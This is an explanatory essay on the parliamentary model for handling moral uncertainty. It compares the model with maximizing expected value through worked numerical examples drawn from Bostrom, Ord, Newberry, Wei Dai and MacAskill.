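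The proposal also gave each bill a separate value for each delegate, although bills may depend on one another. Suppose one bill declares that cows are people and another forbids eating people. A delegate who opposes eating humans but not beef will support the second bill only if she expects the first to fail, so she has to judge combinations of results. Ten bills that can each pass or fail have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so even a modest agenda is hard to think through.

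Bostrom also did not say whether delegates may vote on changes to the parliament itself. Participants in two workshops in Boston considered an AI that makes decisions through such a parliament and is designing a more powerful successor. A majority of its delegates could vote for a successor that represents only their own values, permanently excluding the other delegates. The participants looked for a voting system that would reliably prevent this and found none. One contributor replied that delegates who did not yet know which proposals would come up might agree never to support one of this kind, but expected some to refuse in the hope of excluding their opponents first.

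Newberry and Ord treat the voting cycle as a major theoretical defect. If the parliament considers decisions one at a time, delegates cannot trade votes across them, so it can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Putting more decisions into each session reduces the problem, and a single session covering your whole life would remove it. But nobody could work out what that session would decide, so Newberry and Ord call such a decision "theoretically unimpeachable" but of little or no practical use.

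They recommend using common sense, convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined, and choosing its motions by similar standards. Most people could follow this advice, but it does not settle Jenny's case, because her two choices meet both conditions whether she takes them separately or together.

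## Does the parliament improve on expected value?

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, reported in January 2010 that the economist Robin Hanson had suggested treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Bostrom replied that many ethical systems do not fit that framework, which makes it hard to see how to combine them within it.

### Kantianism as a utility function

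Bostrom's example was Kantianism. If lying has infinitely negative utility, Kantianism overrides every theory that assigns only finite utilities, even at a credence of 0.01%. He allowed that the utilities might be surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. Ten lies could then be worse than one, but 0.01% of an infinite quantity still outweighs every finite one.

A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* later argued that such a function might also miss the structure of Kantianism. A strict Kantian will not lie now even if lying would stop someone from forcing her to tell ten lies later, but a function that subtracts something for every lie scores the single lie above the ten. Another contributor suggested scoring complete courses of action instead, 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. That gives the Kantian answer if forced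 lies don't make a course unacceptable. But it also gives a course with one small lie the same score as one with a murder, and you would still have to decide how much utilitarian happiness the difference between 0 and 1 is worth.

In the parliament, a theory with 0.01% credence gets one delegate in ten thousand, however bad she thinks lying is. She can offer to vote with the others on everything else if they vote for honesty, but she has only one vote to trade. This limit on influence works less well when such a theory has many seats. One contributor proposed that its delegates should always vote for the one right option and refuse every deal, but pointed out that they would then decide everything if they held more than half the seats.

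Bostrom conceded to Hanson that uncertainty recurs at higher levels. You may also be unsure which decision theory is correct, or whether the parliament is the right response to moral uncertainty. He compared this to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. He thought it reasonable to start with moral uncertainty and perhaps extend the method later, for example to conflicts between morality and self-interest. This problem affects expected utility just as much. A reader of Wei Dai's post, 80% inclined towards the more cautious method and 20% towards the other, joked about using an expected-utility calculation "or a vote" to choose between them.

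### Wei Dai's test

Wei Dai set aside the theories that don't fit expected utility and looked for a case where both the parliament and expected value could be applied. In his example, an egoist is unsure only how fast the value of resources grows as she gets more of them. She has 99% credence that it grows with the logarithm of the amount and 1% that it grows with the square root.

There is a 1% chance of a singleton, a single power that controls the world. If one arises, she gets the equivalent of a one-in-5-billion chance of controlling the whole universe, which contains 10¹²⁰ units of resources. Otherwise she gets one 5-billionth of the solar system's 10⁷⁷ units. Project A would raise the chance of a singleton to 1.001%. Project B would make her a million times richer if there is no singleton.

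On the logarithmic view, a millionfold increase is worth 6 in base 10, so B adds 0.99 × 6 ≈ 5.9. On the square-root view, the universe is worth 10⁶⁰, so A adds 0.00001 × 10⁶⁰ / (5 × 10⁹) = 2 × 10⁴⁵.

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic view (99%) | about 0 | 5.9 |
| Square-root view (1%) | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| Weighted sum | 2 × 10⁴³ | 4 × 10³⁴ |

Expected value therefore favours A, but the delegates vote 99 to 1 for B. Wei Dai thought the details of the bargaining would hardly matter with such a large majority.

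The post's further claim that A would still win if it raised the chance of a singleton by only 10⁻³⁰ is mistaken. A would then gain 2 × 10²⁰ on the square-root view, far less than B's 4 × 10³⁶. To win, A must raise the chance by at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. But the post is right that lowering the egoist's credence in the square-root view makes little difference, since A still wins at a credence of one in ten billion.

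Several readers objected to the story because, they said, no world government would hand the universe to a randomly chosen person. Wei Dai replied that the lottery was only a minimum, since a government that could find something better for everyone would presumably do it. Another reader offered a simpler case. Option A has a 0.1% chance of being worth a million and is otherwise worth nothing, while option B is certainly worth 1. A's expected value is 1,000, and this reader thought it silly to choose B. Wei Dai found even choosing A "not quite intuitive", especially with more extreme numbers. Another reader compared the two methods to the mean and the median. The mean is more sensitive to improbable values, but a single extreme value can change it greatly.

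A more damaging objection was that the weighted sum treats one unit on the logarithmic scale as worth one unit on the square-root scale. If controlling the universe is instead worth 1 on both scales, B gains 5.9 / 120 ≈ 0.05 on the logarithmic view, A gains 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the square-root view, and expected value chooses B. Expected value chooses A only at some exchange rates between the scales, so Wei Dai's case contains the problem of intertheoretic comparison that it was meant to avoid.

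### Ord's reply

Ord replied that he and Bostrom "would simply multiply it out". He thought resources probably matter for what you do with them, so how their value grows is a question of fact on any plausible moral theory. If happiness is what matters, for example, the common unit is the amount of happiness the resources would produce. He wanted to use bargaining only in cases without such a unit. Wei Dai objected that what a person does with resources depends on what she values, which she doesn't know.

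Ord also rejected the 99-to-1 vote. With two theories, simple majority rule is the same as following your favourite theory. He preferred either the random dictator, which would give A a 1% chance, or a parliament whose delegates could bargain over future decisions or even all conceivable ones. The square-root delegate could then give up most later votes to win this one.

Wei Dai assumed no later decisions, and in that case the parliament chooses B with certainty under the rule in Bostrom's post. Even with later decisions, a delegate for a theory with a credence of one in ten billion could not offer enough to win, although maximizing expected value would still mean choosing A. This difference counts against the parliament only if you think such an improbable theory should decide the matter. Bostrom and Ord could reply that preventing this was one of the parliament's attractions.

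Asked why he would use expected value, Ord said that when people depart from it in cases where they could use it, you can normally find examples in which they seem to choose wrongly. For example, someone might exploit them through a series of trades. Wei Dai suspected that the delegates would notice this and choose differently. They could if they considered all the trades together, but a parliament that votes on one trade at a time can pay a fee on each of three trades and end up where it started. Wei Dai's stronger reply was that if exploitation is a reason to use expected value, it is also a reason to use it for moral uncertainty in general, and to discard the moral theories that don't fit.

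Newberry and Ord later accepted much of this, writing that such problems push one towards maximising expected choiceworthiness. But they also think a method can hardly avoid both these problems and fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that, under factual uncertainty, any method must be reckless, letting tiny chances of huge gains dominate, or excessively timid about such chances, or have preferences that sometimes fail to form a consistent ranking. If the result carries over to moral uncertainty, problems like the parliament's voting cycles are almost unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism.

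### Paying for moral inquiry

A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that the delegates have no reason to pay for moral inquiry. Imagine a parliament in which one theory has 60 seats and another has 40. You could spend a year studying the arguments, after which the first theory would have 80 seats, with probability 2/3, or 20, with probability 1/3. Its delegates expect

2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 20 = 60

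seats, as many as they have now, and the other side still expects 40. The same is true of any inquiry, because if you expected the arguments to raise your credence in a theory, you should raise it already. Delegates who care only about their expected share will not give up anything to have the inquiry.

A person who maximises expected choiceworthiness would give something up to study the theories before acting. Suppose following the true theory is worth 10 and following the false one is worth 0. If she follows the first theory now, with 60% credence in it, she can expect 6. If she studies first, she will follow whichever theory then has 80% credence and can expect 8, so the inquiry is worth up to 2.

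Delegates with a good bargain may even oppose an inquiry. In the earlier example, each of the two theories won the issue it valued at 10. If P's delegates had more than 10/11 of the seats, they would insist on better terms, because the lottery alone would be worth more than 10 to them. Q's delegates might therefore reasonably try to stop any inquiry that could raise P's share above 10/11.

The commenter suggested letting each delegate predict the results as though her own theory were true. If the first theory is true, the probability that the inquiry supports it rises from 2/3 to

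(0.8 × 2/3) / 0.6 = 8/9,

and its delegates expect 8/9 × 80 + 1/9 × 20 ≈ 73.3 seats. By the same reasoning, the second theory's delegates expect 60 seats instead of 40. Both sides now want the inquiry. Another reader worried that this amounted to fixing the conclusion in advance. The commenter replied that delegates could not reinterpret the results afterwards to suit themselves, and would only differ in what they predicted.

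The repair makes delegates value inquiry, but not by the right amount. The seats they expect add up to 133 in a parliament of 100. They would also give something up for an inquiry that left the first theory with either 55 or 70 seats, even though that theory would win every vote in both cases without any trades. The calculation assumes that good arguments are more likely to turn up for a true theory than for a false one. The readers who doubted that anything could be evidence for a moral theory would not accept that assumption.

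### Is bargaining expected value in disguise?

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament is better than expected value at finding compromises. Their argument is geometrical, but a numerical example illustrates it. Option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, B is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 on both. Whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories, either A or B has a higher weighted sum than the compromise. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that an option that is fairly good on both theories is more appropriate than one that is barely acceptable on one of them.

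But the voting rule they recommend would not choose this compromise either. If the two theories have equal credence, delegates who vote for their favourites expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so none would accept a compromise worth 5. At any other credences, at least one side expects more than 5.5 and would also reject it.

A compromise worth 7 on both theories is better than the lottery for all the delegates, as long as each theory has at least a third of the seats. It also has the highest weighted sum over the same range of credences if one unit on the first theory equals one on the second. If one unit on the first counts for ten on the second, however, it has the highest sum only when credence in the first theory is between about 5% and 17%. The parliament's advantage here is that it needs no exchange rate between the theories.

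Participants in the 2014 discussion wondered whether bargaining was just a way of setting an exchange rate. One suspected that it was equivalent to rescaling each theory's values by some rule and adding them up. Another tested this with the example of a person who is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
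| Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories are mirror images of each other, so any rule that ignores their names must rescale them in the same way. With a credence of 2/3 in theory 1, the weighted sum is higher for A than for B. It is equal for C and D, since 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2.

The contributor calculated the bargain with Nash's formula, using the random dictator as the disagreement point. Without a deal, the expected value is 1 under theory 1 and ½ under theory 2. If the delegates agree on A in the first choice and on C with probability y in the second, the expected values become 1 + y/2 and 1 − y. The gains are y/2 and ½ − y, and their product is largest when y = 1/4. Using the credences as exponents on the gains gives y = 1/3.

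The two methods conflict when the credence is slightly above 2/3, but not at exactly 2/3, where the sum is the same for C, D and every lottery over them.

| | Chance of C at credence 2/3 | Chance of C at credence 0.7 | Credence above which C is likelier than D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | undecided | 100% | 0.67 |
| Nash, equal exponents | 25% | 32.5% | 0.78 |
| Nash, exponents by credence | 33.3% | 41.5% | 0.74 |

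At 0.7, the weighted sum selects C with certainty, while both bargains still favour D. So bargaining differs from rescaling by a fixed rule and adding.

The contributor who devised this test also brought up a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It implies that if no alternative would be better on one theory without being worse on another, the choice maximises some weighted sum. So after a successful bargain, you can always find weights that fit it, but those weights may change with the credences and with what the theories prefer. In this example, the only weights that fit a lottery between C and D are two to one, and they give every such lottery the same total, so they don't determine which one to choose. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about parliaments in general by noting that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, but not every calculation that results in one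 is a multiplication of primes.

### Equal variance

When a LessWrong user asked about the parliamentary model in 2012, William MacAskill divided the cases much as Ord had. He thought expected utility was the right method where theories can be compared, with no need for a parliament. Where they can't be compared, he thought something like the parliament was right, but called Bostrom and Ord's version "more of a suggestion than a concrete proposal". His preferred version had no delegates. It rescaled the incomparable theories so that their values had equal variance (the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean), and then maximised expected value. MacAskill credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with persuading him.

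This rescaling limits each theory's influence roughly as a fixed number of seats does. A participant in *Polymath-style attack* said of rescaling in general that a theory can have a large gap between two options only if it has smaller gaps elsewhere. For example, a theory that scores one option at 10 and three at 0 has a gap of 2.3 after rescaling, compared with 2 if it scores two at 10 and two at 0. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues kept the same division of cases. Their default was to maximise expected choiceworthiness, and they included a chapter on "variance voting" for theories that measure differences in value on scales that cannot be compared.

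When there are only two options, giving every theory equal variance also gives every theory the same gap between the options, so the option with more credence behind it wins. In the deathbed choice, with credences of 51% and 49%, the 51% side therefore wins, as it does under majority rule. Adding a third option can change the result, even if you would never choose it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
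| Theory 1 (90%) | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Theory 2 (10%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, A wins by nine to one. Adding C greatly increases the variance of theory 1, so rescaling shrinks its gap between A and B to 0.2, while theory 2's gap is 2.1. A's weighted advantage is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B's is 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, so B wins. You could avoid this by measuring variance over every option you might ever face instead of only those currently available. But Newberry and Ord compare that choice to the parliament's own dilemma over how many decisions to settle in one session.
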